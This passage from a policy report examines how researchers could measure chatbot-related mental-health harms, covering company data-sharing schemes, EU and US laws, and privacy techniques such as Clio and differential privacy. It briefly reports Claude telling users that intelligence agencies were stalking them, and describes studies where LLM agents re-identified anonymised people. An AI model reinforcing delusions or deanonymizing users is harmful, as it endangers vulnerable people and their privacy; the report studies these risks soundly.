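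A perfect score on ten conversations is weak evidence. A classifier that is right 75% of the time would get all ten right about once in 18 attempts, and the team had adjusted the wording to fit these same ten. The team also checked that the answers varied across 10,000 WildChat conversations, but that doesn't show the answers were correct. Anthropic found that some questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, where casual and creative use is less common.

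The errors don't necessarily make Anthropic look better. In its instructions, Anthropic encourages Claude to describe harmful behaviour plainly, and Claude tends to find a problem whenever it is asked for one. For example, it may label ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore advises against using these descriptions to estimate how common a harm is. It recommends fixed categories instead, with an option for "nothing notable".

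### Could the pilot have measured delusions?

The researchers could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. Each group had its own random sample, and Anthropic says only that it might support research over time in future. Its software already checks that each published category includes a minimum number of accounts, so the company could probably report the number in each without revealing whose they are.

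Anthropic doesn't list any sensitive topics as off limits, and Stanford's results include a category for personal medical guidance. None of the three groups set out to measure delusions or suicidal crises, but a later group could. In Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations, 0.076% had severe potential for reality distortion. At that rate, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 190 of these, give or take 27 by chance. Researchers who repeated the count each year could detect a rise of a third or more.

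Comparing groups would be much harder. If 190 conversations were divided evenly among ten countries, each would have only 19, and the software suppresses any category that falls below its minimum size. Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially to protect privacy. This would make rare harms harder to study unless the samples also grew, and the pilot was already slow and expensive to run. Anthropic's staff read every description before releasing it.

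### OpenAI's usage data

OpenAI regularly publishes statistics, called Signals, on how many people use ChatGPT, where they live, and how much of their use is for work. In *Download data and methodology*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) invite anyone to use and adapt the data if they credit the source. Signals provides data but no funding, and nobody has to apply. OpenAI chooses the questions, the sample and the classifiers. Adoption figures by country could help outsiders estimate the denominators for rates of harm, but OpenAI doesn't list mental health among the subjects covered.

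*How People Use ChatGPT*, a study of OpenAI's internal data, began when the company's chief economist proposed it to the Harvard economist David Deming, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). The study left out users who weren't logged in, under-18s, those who had opted out of having their chats used for training, and those whose accounts had been deleted or banned, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*. These exclusions may be sensible in a study of work and writing, but in a study of harm they would remove everyone under 18 and anyone who deleted their account after a crisis.

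In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) invited proposals for its Economic Research Exchange, which gives researchers funding and approved data on how people use OpenAI's products. Each project receives $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, for a total of $115,000 over a full year. Researchers do the analysis themselves but must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI rules out sharing conversations "under any circumstances".

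The Exchange could nevertheless support some research that Anthropic's pilot could not. It accepts projects of up to a year that track outcomes over time, and OpenAI asks applicants how detailed the data must be and whether they want to link it to other sources. The suggested topics include the effects of AI on caregiving, use of time and navigating health care. Researchers could, for example, test whether visits to psychiatric clinics rose faster in regions where people spent more time on ChatGPT. But OpenAI selects proposals partly by their relevance to its economic priorities, and economists lead most of the 14 projects in the OpenAI cohort announced in August.

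OpenAI also has more say over publication than Anthropic does. Researchers keep independence in design and analysis, but they must share interim findings and publish through an agreed "OpenAI review path". The review's aims include accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context", and the last could justify a request for almost any change. The terms don't mention a veto, but a researcher who disagreed with OpenAI might be unable to publish the data needed to settle the disagreement.

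### Grants without data

OpenAI's two main grant programmes on psychological effects provide only money. In December 2025, OpenAI announced up to $2 million in grants of $5,000 to $100,000 each (*Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health*, 2025), and more than 1,000 people or teams applied. The suggested topics suit small studies. They include how people in different cultures express distress and what users who have been through a crisis find helpful. An internal panel chose the winners, and OpenAI notified them but did not name them in its January update.

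The second programme is larger. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers $5 million in total, and up to $1 million per project, for research on people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's experts and advisers choose the projects, and say they will favour those that can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not the findings suit AI companies. Grantees must send OpenAI an interim update in early 2027 and a final report. OpenAI encourages them to publish but doesn't require it.

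*The Experiment Already Running* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post critical of the programme, points out that this does not guarantee a right to publish. It also notes that OpenAI planned to notify winners by mid-November, about four months before the interim update, and that ethics approval for research on minors could take half that time. However, the public terms do not give OpenAI the right to approve or delay a paper, and the update need only include early findings "where appropriate".

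The lack of usage data is a bigger problem. One of the programme's priorities is to study how outcomes vary with the time teenagers spend on AI. OpenAI has data on time spent using ChatGPT, but the grant doesn't include it, so researchers must rely on donated records or on teenagers' own estimates, which are likely to be inaccurate. Grant money also can't easily provide a large enough sample to study rare symptoms. If 10,000 teenagers joined a study and all used ChatGPT, OpenAI's overall percentage implies that about seven would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

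Other grants have the same gap. Anthropic is offering $5 million, model access and technical help for independent tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. Vota (2026) reports in *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* that typical grants are $500,000 to $1.5 million and that Anthropic will not veto or delay findings. These publication terms are better than OpenAI's, but the money pays for testing chatbots, which doesn't show how many people come to harm. OpenAI also ran a youth and wellbeing grant for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but its legal and communications staff had to approve each award.

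### Transluce and the companies that share less

OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce information about how real people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. None of the grants include such information. Transluce tested 77 versions of AI models with simulated users, and it used the information partly to check how well those simulated users matched real ones. It has since published a dataset based on the information, along with a template of the agreements it signed with the companies. The dataset describes how people talk about mental health, but it doesn't show what happened to them.

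Google DeepMind contributed less. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, it gave Transluce special access to compare its chatbot app with the interface that developers use, but Transluce doesn't list it as a source of usage information. The comparison was still valuable because most outside tests use the developer versions, and researchers had reason to worry that these tests missed important safeguards in the apps. Apart from banners pointing to sources of help, the apps were generally no safer than the developer versions.

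Transluce also tested models from Meta and from SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, but names neither company among those that gave it special access. None of the arrangements described here include companion services such as Character.AI and Replika. This is a serious gap because people use these services specifically for companionship, and figures from ChatGPT or Claude may be a poor guide to what happens on them.

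### Who controls each scheme

| Scheme | What it provides | Who chooses the question | Who chooses the sample and classifier | Company's say over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | Data | Researchers | Anthropic draws the sample; researchers write the categories and Claude applies them | Review on four grounds |
| OpenAI's Signals | Data | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI decides what to release |
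| OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange | Money and data | Researchers, within OpenAI's priorities | OpenAI approves the data; researchers analyse it | Agreed review path |
| OpenAI's mental health grants | Money | Researchers, if OpenAI's panel agrees | Researchers, with their own data | None in the public terms |
| OpenAI's teen research programme | Money | Researchers, if OpenAI's panel agrees | Researchers, with their own data | None in the public terms, but publication is optional |
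| Transluce's evaluation | Data and access to models | Transluce | Companies supply usage information; Transluce designs the test | Set by agreements, with a published template |

Researchers have the most freedom when companies give them no data. When companies share data, nobody outside appears able to check that it is complete. The Stanford team can confirm that its totals add up, but it has to trust that Anthropic drew the 249,834 conversations at random. Facebook's partners were in the same position when their dataset left out half of its American users. There is no sign of a similar gap in Anthropic's data, but the privacy testers Anthropic hired were looking for ways to identify users, not for missing conversations.

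An auditor could close this gap without giving researchers any conversations. The auditor would visit the company, compare the number of conversations in its logs with the number eligible for sampling, and draw the random sample. Someone with permission to read a few hundred conversations could also measure the classifier's errors.

### Are the companies releasing only what suits them?

Researchers interviewed by Guo argue that AI companies release only the data they want people to see. Anka Reuel of the AI Observatory says "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' reports. Mills Rodrigo partly blames the companies' "intentional opacity" for the shortage of evidence on mental health.

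Selective release can mislead people even if every published number is correct. Suppose six companies each measure how many of their users show signs of delusion, and publish the result only if it has fallen since the previous year. If the figure rises at three companies and falls at the other three, the public will see only the three falls.

OpenAI's record partly fits this pattern. It has kept reporting better replies to people in distress, but apparently hasn't updated its October 2025 estimates of how many there are. It did publish those estimates even though Adam Raine's parents had sued it about two months earlier, and Platformer gave it credit for doing so. Anthropic has also published unflattering findings, reporting that worrying conversations became more common during 2025 and that Claude had told users that intelligence agencies were stalking them.

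In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) argue that companies give grants for studies too small to reach a conclusion, withhold the records that would help most, and then benefit from the resulting uncertainty. OpenAI's largest mental health grant was less than a sixth of $642,918, the median project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024. Matias and Epps add that grieving families who blame a technology company often refuse to talk to scientists who take its money. Researchers who accept such grants could therefore miss some of the cases they need to count.

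The largest grants in the teen programme, which OpenAI announced nine months later, exceed that median, so the programme addresses the complaint about size but not the one about records. The criticism is also too broad for some of the smaller projects. A $50,000 study of the slang teenagers use to mention suicide could improve a classifier without any data from OpenAI, although it could not show whether ChatGPT raises the risk of suicide.

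The companies have good reasons for some of their caution. Anthropic worries that outsiders could link a named person to a conversation about bankruptcy or a serious illness, and details of how users evade safeguards could help others do the same. But OpenAI could publish its classifiers' error rates and the number of different users flagged over a year without revealing anything about an individual, so privacy doesn't explain why it hasn't. Cost isn't a convincing explanation either, because OpenAI already maintains Signals, now in its third version, and could add its six percentages on distress to each release.

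Legal risk probably explains more. According to SmarterArticles, a court combined about a dozen California cases against OpenAI for pretrial proceedings in February 2026. The Raine family accuses the company of failing to warn users, which OpenAI denies. A published estimate that a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning could help plaintiffs in such a case argue that the company knew of the danger. Matias and Epps cite a court ruling that Meta's leaders had pressed its researchers to "amend their research to limit Meta's potential liability". A company may also decide it is safer not to measure a harm at all, since internal figures can come out in court.

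Companies that disclose data also risk bad publicity. The AI Incident Database has an entry on OpenAI because of the percentages it published, while competitors that had published nothing had no such entry, even if their users were in just as much distress.

A company could make its figures more credible by announcing in advance what it will measure, how and when, and then publishing whatever it finds. It would still look worse than competitors that stayed silent, and it could abandon the commitment after a bad year. If all the large chatbot companies published the same measures at the same time, none would look worse just for publishing, but no company can make its competitors take part.

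## Which laws give outsiders access to chatbot data?

A law can make all the large companies share data at once. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 goes furthest. Its strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, added ChatGPT to the list of services subject to these duties.

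Article 40 of the Act requires these services to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks" in the EU. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), these risks include harm to minors, public health and people's physical and mental well-being. Research on delusions or dependence among ChatGPT users fits that list.

### How a researcher gets private data

Article 40(4) covers data that a company keeps to itself. Only a "vetted researcher" can have it, meaning someone whom a regulator has approved for one particular project. Ireland's media regulator sets out seven conditions in Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025). Applicants must:

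- belong to a research organisation, which can be a civil society group if it does scientific research
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who is funding the project
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- show that they need the data, for as long as they ask to have it
- study a systemic risk in the EU and what the company does about it
- commit to publishing their results free of charge.

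Applicants have to show that they are independent of commercial interests, not just disclose them. A team that has taken grant money from OpenAI might therefore struggle to get OpenAI's data.

The application then goes through these steps:

1. The researchers apply through an EU website, with a separate application for each service. They can send it to the Digital Services Coordinator (the national regulator for the DSA) in their own country, or to the coordinator where the company has its EU base. For OpenAI that is Coimisiún na Meán.
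2. If they apply at home, their own coordinator makes an initial assessment and forwards it. Coimisiún na Meán still makes the decision.
3. Within 80 working days, Coimisiún na Meán either explains why it is refusing or sends OpenAI a "reasoned request". This is a formal demand that sets the dates and conditions of access. The regulator can take longer if it gives reasons.
4. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes, on either of two grounds. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, such as trade secrets.
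5. Coimisiún na Meán rules on the objection within another 15 days. If OpenAI still disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The regulator can decline, and mediation cannot force it to change its decision.

Much of this procedure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), usually called the delegated act. Before it took effect in October 2025, researchers had a right to private data but no working procedure for claiming it.

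The delegated act allows 20 working days to start a mediation and 40 to finish it. A company that used every step could keep researchers waiting for about 33 weeks: 16 for the decision, four for the objection and 13 for the mediation. A court case would take longer. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, explains that a company that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law.

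### What researchers could ask for

The delegated act lists individual users' engagement histories, A/B test results, and logs of changes to content moderation systems among the data that researchers can request. Engagement histories would show how chatbot use is divided between light and heavy users. OpenAI's live comparisons of GPT-5.1 with older models look like A/B tests of this kind, so researchers could request the rates that the company left out of its public account.

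Companies must publish a catalogue of the data they hold. The catalogue should cover the risks they have identified in their own assessments, and researchers can ask for data that aren't in it. The regulator can require researchers to analyse sensitive data inside a secure computing environment. A company can't refuse a request only because sharing the data would be bad for business, though commercial concerns may justify stricter security.

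Researchers could make a useful first request without seeking any conversations. They could ask how many different EU users OpenAI's classifiers flagged for signs of psychosis or mania over a week, a month and a year, broken down by hours of use, and how often the classifiers are wrong. At OpenAI's published rate of 0.07%, about 70,000 of 100 million weekly users would show such signs, compared with a few dozen people in the Rutgers panel.

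OpenAI could reply that it has never calculated an annual figure. The regulator is supposed to check such claims, but the act accepts that a company can't share data that don't exist. The researchers would then have to request the underlying records and count the users themselves. That request would be far more intrusive and harder to justify as proportionate. They couldn't get records that OpenAI has already deleted, such as old safety summaries.

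Other researchers would also have trouble checking the results. According to Coimisiún na Meán, vetted researchers can't show the data to peer reviewers or to colleagues outside the approved team, and they need a new approval to use the same data for another project. A second team could apply for the same data but might wait just as long.

Someone would also have to check that the data were complete, since Facebook once left out half of its American users without noticing. The DSA's annual independent audits could include this check, but the companies choose their own auditors, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*.

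### Public data and the fine on X

Article 40(12) is simpler. Researchers apply directly to the company for data that are publicly accessible on its service, and they don't need to belong to a research organisation. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) notes that the DSA doesn't clearly define "publicly accessible data", which leaves companies room to decide what to include.

Article 40(12) can give researchers access to millions of posts on a social network, but for ChatGPT it covers little more than the conversations that users have published through share links, which are a poor sample. It doesn't entitle researchers to private chats or to unpublished figures on who uses ChatGPT or for how long.

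The Commission enforced this part of the law on 5 December 2025, when it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, the Commission took the view that X could not charge researchers fees that restricted their work or reject them for having no affiliation. X had also turned down researchers from outside the EU, although the law requires only that the research concern risks in the EU.

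Enforcement was slow, however. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and accepted the company's plan for putting things right in July 2026, according to the European Commission's list of the services it supervises. A chatbot company could replace its model several times in that period. The part of the decision on researchers concerned public data, so it gives little idea of how quickly the Commission would act if a company withheld private data from a vetted researcher.

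### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

The DSA has no category for chatbots, but it defines an online search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, February 2026) argues that this wording covers a chatbot that reads web pages and writes an answer instead of listing links.

The European Commission agreed. In its announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, it called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can, among other things, respond to questions by searching the web. OpenAI did not contest this description, according to Olaizola Rosenblat. The media lawyer Tobias Mast considers the classification defensible, since many people use ChatGPT as a search engine. But in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT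 wirft Fragen auf*, Mast (2026) adds that some of the DSA's rules fit chatbots badly because lawmakers wrote them for services that distribute other people's content.

The DSA makes services publish their average monthly EU user numbers every six months, which already provides one denominator for calculating rates of harm. OpenAI reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, up from 120.4 million in October 2025. This denominator is crude because it leaves out people who only chat and doesn't show users' ages or how long they use the service.

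The new duties begin in January 2027, so as of early December 2026 researchers can't yet use Article 40(4) to get data from OpenAI. The Commission's announcement gives the companies four months, "i.e. by January 2027", and four months from 31 August is the end of December. News reports give different dates, and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November.

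### Do the duties cover ordinary conversation?

Someone may spend the night discussing a private revelation with ChatGPT without it ever searching the web. Researchers' access to that conversation depends on how much of ChatGPT the Commission has designated. The Commission hasn't published the decision, and its list still described the text as "not yet available" on 6 November.

The duties may apply only to search. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the Commission has limited a designation before, when it designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messaging. They also point out that the 159.1 million search users are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience.

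The case for covering ordinary chat rests on the duty to assess risks. Under Article 34, a company must examine risks from its service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be one. In its announcement, the Commission also claims the power to investigate "any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that even if the chat function isn't a related system, the design of the underlying model affects what search users see, so OpenAI would still have to assess that design.

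Separating search from chat would also be difficult. Users no longer have to select a search mode, because the software determines when a question needs the web. Suppose a conversation has 300 messages and ChatGPT searches the web for six of them. Researchers who received only those six exchanges couldn't tell how a user's belief had developed over the other 294. They would also miss every user whose conversations never led to a search, so they couldn't calculate a rate of harm for all ChatGPT users.

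The broader reading therefore makes more sense for mental health, which the Commission's announcement names among the risks the companies must assess. But OpenAI could challenge that reading, and Verfassungsblog noted in February that no court had yet interpreted how the definition of a search engine applies to generative AI.

### Which chatbots stay outside

ChatGPT is the only general-purpose chatbot with its own entry on the Commission's list. Claude, Character.AI, Replika and Google's Gemini app are not on the list, although Google Search is. Mast expects the Commission to add other chatbots with similar search functions once they pass 45 million users.

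The rules can also apply to a chatbot that is part of a larger designated service. In *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, Stieffatre quotes a Commission source who contrasted ChatGPT with Grok, which is built into X. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation systems in January 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study AI Overviews, the summaries in Google Search, and whether they draw readers away from news sites.

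Companion apps are much less likely to qualify. Even Character.AI, one of the best known, appears to have far fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The threshold makes sense for risks that grow with audience size, such as election disinformation, but works badly for a small service whose users talk to it for hours.

### The first applications

Researchers have used the new route less than they expected to. When Coimisiún na Meán surveyed potential applicants in September 2025, 103 researchers planned to make a total of 602 applications in the first year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what’s next*. By May 2026, 49 researchers had used the route, according to MLex's *Researchers' data access discussed with big tech at European Commission meeting* (2026). AI risks were among the most common subjects.

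Researchers who have experience with the process can still be refused. One team, two of whose members had taken part in a pilot, applied for data from TikTok on 28 October 2025, the day the EU website opened. In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the team says it received a rejection from Coimisiún na Meán on 19 February, after about 80 working days. The application had failed five of the seven conditions.

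The regulator may have had good reasons, since it decides who can see people's private data. But a team that fails and reapplies can lose most of a year before the company can object. On 19 May, the Commission and several coordinators met the companies to help launch the first data requests. Around mid-year, Matheson was still waiting for the Irish regulator to issue its first reasoned request.

Applications for ChatGPT data will raise problems that none of these cases has tested. Conversations about delusions or suicide contain health data, for which EU privacy law requires a special legal justification. The delegated act recognises research and substantial public interest as possible grounds, but applicants must also show that they have assessed the risks to users.

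### Incident reports under AI laws

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the DSA, requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in recruitment and education, and the most powerful general-purpose models. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the two kinds of report go to different authorities, that nobody has to combine or publish them, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms.

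These reports could add to the count of known harms if outsiders ever saw them, but they would not show how many people used the system without an incident. Like newspaper stories, they would also miss any harm that nobody notices or connects to the chatbot.

The AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how these perform in use, and a voluntary code of practice asks for something similar from the makers of the most powerful models. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither the Act nor the code specifies how to analyse the data. Companies could therefore comply while counting different things. They also wouldn't have to share the results with outsiders.

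American laws on the most advanced models are narrower still. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, require reports of catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. A single user's psychosis or suicide falls well below the threshold for catastrophic harm.

### California's count of crisis referrals

Another California law, SB 243, deals directly with companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. That definition could include some general-purpose chatbots. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain a procedure for responding to suicidal users, for example by referring them to a crisis line.

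From July 2027, operators must also report once a year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report gives the number of times the operator referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describes the operator's procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. It can't include personal information. The office must publish the data on its website, whereas the AI Act's incident reports aren't public.

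But the law requires operators to report the number of referrals, not the number of people who received them or the number who used the chatbot. Suppose two operators each report 100,000 referrals. The first referred 100,000 of its 50 million users (0.2%) once each. The second referred 5,000 of its 1 million users (0.5%) 20 times each. Someone reading the two reports couldn't tell that the second operator referred a larger share of its users.

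A higher count could also mean better protection, since an operator that improves its detection will make more referrals even if its users are no more distressed. An operator that misses most suicidal users would report a reassuringly low number. The state could fix much of this, without revealing what anyone had said, by also requiring operators to report the number of active users, the number of different users referred, and the classifier's error rates.

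### What American and British regulators can demand

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use existing law to make companies hand over the usage totals needed to calculate rates of harm. In September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they measure and monitor harm from chatbots that act as companions, especially harm to children, and how they make money from users' engagement.

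These orders reach further than the DSA in one respect, because they include Character.AI. The FTC can require written answers to specific questions, so it could ask every company for the same breakdown of users by age and hours of use. But the companies send their answers to the FTC, not to researchers. The agency can publish a report, but the law limits how much of the companies' confidential business information it can disclose. Its last comparable study, of social media and video services, took from December 2020, when it issued the orders, to September 2024, when it published the report. After a similar delay, the figures would describe chatbots that people had long stopped using.

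In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers write regulations that require online services to share information with independent researchers studying online safety. The Act doesn't itself entitle anyone to data, since the regulations have to set out who qualifies, what they can request and how the regulator enforces the requirement.

The British power also depends on which services the Online Safety Act covers. In November 2024 Ofcom, the communications regulator, said the Act covers services on which users share chatbots they have made, and chatbots that search several websites. It could exclude a chatbot that only talks to one person. Ministers have since said they want to bring all chatbots under the rules on illegal content, but that would help researchers only if the access regulations covered private conversations or statistics about them.

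Proposals in the US Congress have a similar gap. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which grew out of Persily's draft, would let approved researchers obtain data from large platforms. Its 2023 version defines a platform as a service that people use mainly to interact with content from other users, which describes Facebook but not ChatGPT. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to check users' ages. As introduced, it gives researchers no right of access to data. The age checks would at least give companies better counts of how many minors try to use their services.

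Congress could combine the two approaches by extending the research bill's definition to cover chatbots. It would also need a threshold based on hours of use as well as number of users, or companion apps would again fall outside the law.

### Twenty million conversations in a copyright case

An American court has forced OpenAI to hand over far more conversations than any researcher has received. The New York Times and other publishers are suing the company for copyright infringement, and wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. They asked for 120 million conversations but accepted a sample of 20 million, from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and provide only the relevant conversations. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered it to hand over all 20 million with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the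 order in January 2026.

The publishers needed the whole sample to work out how often ChatGPT copies articles, just as epidemiologists need to know the size of a population to work out how common a disease is. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. That may be true, but the publishers could not calculate a rate from the relevant conversations alone.

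Researchers could also learn a great deal about mental health from such a sample. If severe reality distortion were as common in it as in Anthropic's study of Claude (0.076% of conversations), it would contain about 15,200 examples. But a confidentiality order lets the lawyers and their experts use the conversations only for the lawsuit. A random sample of conversations also doesn't include users' complete histories. Lawsuits over suicides can bring out one person's whole history, but they don't show how many others had similar conversations and came to no harm.

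Users had objected even before the order for the 20 million conversations. In May 2025 the court told OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had erased or held in a temporary mode. Some users tried to intervene. One argued that he had discussed sensitive personal and business matters with ChatGPT believing he could delete the conversations. The judge refused to let him join the case. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted conversations ended that September.

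Removing names did not fully answer the objection, because people often identify themselves in what they write. The district judge gave weight to the fact that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the police have tapped. But someone who confides in a chatbot has not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers or a university's psychiatrists read the conversation. If such orders became routine, the people with the most to hide might stop confiding in chatbots or move to services that keep no records, and researchers would lose data on some of the users they most need to count.

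## How can harm be counted without exposing conversations?

Researchers can get a rate of harm without reading conversations themselves if someone else or a program reads them and reports a number, in a way that protects users and that outsiders can check. Companies could instead release the text with names removed, but this protects users much less than it once did.

### Why removing names is not enough

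A long chat can identify the person who wrote it even if it contains no names. If someone mentions being a vet in a small town, having twins and looking after a father with Parkinson's, most of their neighbours would know who it was.

Strangers can now make such connections cheaply with language models. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, an AI agent with web search correctly named 226 of the users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The team also tried the agent on interviews that Anthropic had published, with some details removed, in which 33 scientists discussed their use of AI. The agent probably identified nine of the scientists,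 though nobody could confirm this with certainty.

In October 2026, Wen and Li published *AgentDoxx*, a larger test with 822 artificial interviews. They built each one from public information about a real person, so they knew the right answers. The best models named the person in 47% to 48% of the interviews, and anyone can download two of those models. Masking names and places helped little. In a sample of interviews that the models had identified, at least one model still named the person in 85% of them after masking.

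These rates are probably too high for ordinary chatbot users, because both teams chose people who had put a lot about themselves online. Wen and Li found 43 convincing matches among all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, or 3.4%. But their artificial interviews contain only about 800 words of answers each, while the 19 people with delusional spirals averaged more than 20,000 messages with their chatbots. An ex-partner or employer who already knows the user would not need to search the web to identify them.

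Automatic filters also miss a lot. *WildChat*'s creators had already removed personal information from that public collection once before *Trust No Bot* (2024) examined it, but a detector still found what it classed as personal information in more than 70% of users' messages. Such detectors can also flag harmless names. However, almost 15% of messages mentioned a sensitive subject, such as drug use or sexual preferences, which a filter for names would not remove.

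### Anthropic's summaries of groups

Anthropic's tool, Clio, avoids releasing any text that users wrote. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Clio*:

1. **Extraction.** Claude reads each conversation and answers questions about it, such as what the user wants. Each answer is a "facet". For open questions, Claude writes at most two sentences and has instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details. If the question has a fixed set of answers, the software just adds them up.
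2. **Clustering.** Software converts each written answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. It then groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. **Minimum group sizes.** The software drops any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Description.** A larger model reads a sample of answers from the group, along with similar answers from outside it, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
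5. **Automated privacy check.** Another model scores each description from 1 (identifies a person or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). A score of 3 means that the details narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Clio removes descriptions that score below 3.

In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the originals contained private information by this standard, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. A language model made these judgments. It was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details.

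Before publishing the data from its 2026 pilot, Anthropic hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack it. Anthropic gave them the group descriptions, two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more. They could not identify any user, though they linked one group to a popular piece of open-source software. Anthropic had asked them to assume an attacker who works only from published material. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue in *CLIOPATRA* that this assumption is too optimistic and that layers of informal protection are not enough. They extracted private details from artificial medical chats in a local copy of the system.

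Clio's groups are also a poor way to count harm. Each conversation goes into only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If someone asks for help with a job application and then mentions wanting to die, the conversation may be grouped with those about job applications. Running Clio twice on the same data also produces different groups. Having Claude answer a fixed question about every conversation, such as whether the user expresses suicidal thoughts, avoids both problems.

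### OpenAI's fixed categories

OpenAI relies on fixed questions. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, software first removed personal details from users' messages. A language model then sorted each message into categories the researchers had chosen beforehand, and the researchers worked with the totals. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a table with a row for each record and a column for each question. Researchers can use such a table to see how the answers are related, such as whether requests for personal advice are more common in long conversations, but they can't use it to discover a harm that none of the questions cover.

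If the scrubbing software misses a name, it does little damage because the published tables contain no text. OpenAI can also connect a user's messages without anyone reading them. In OpenAI's study of emotional use, Phang and colleagues used an account identifier to link classifier results to survey answers, but not to add any other information about the person. The same method would let OpenAI count how many different users are in distress each year.

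Tables of counts can still identify people when the numbers are small. If a table shows that one seventeen-year-old in a small town had signs of psychosis, classmates may guess who it was. Hiding small numbers doesn't always prevent this. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, where 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium. Anyone can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration.

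### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy adds random noise to published figures. This sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a result.

Let D be a company's records and D′ the same records with one person left out. M is a method that produces a published result and involves some randomness. The method is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S:

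Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. The company chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives stronger privacy. Including a person's data can make any result at most 11% more likely at ε = 0.1, and up to 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1. This limit holds however much an attacker already knows about the person. Some methods add a tiny probability, δ, to the right-hand side, which makes the guarantee slightly weaker.

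For a count, the simplest way to meet this condition is the Laplace mechanism:

published count = true count + noise

probability density of noise x = (ε ÷ 2) × e^(−ε|x|)

Small amounts of noise are the most likely, and larger amounts quickly become rare. If each person can change the true count by at most one, adding or removing someone shifts the distribution of published figures by at most one. This changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of no more than e^ε, as the definition requires. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 ÷ ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1 and 14 at ε = 0.1.

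OpenAI reported that 0.07% of its users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If a company has records on 10,000 teenagers and the same rate applies to them, seven would show these signs. The table compares those seven with the 560,000 people the rate implies among 800 million users.

| True count | Likely published count at ε = 1 | Likely published count at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 to 10 | −23 to 37 |
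| 560,000 | 559,997 to 560,003 | 559,970 to 560,030 |

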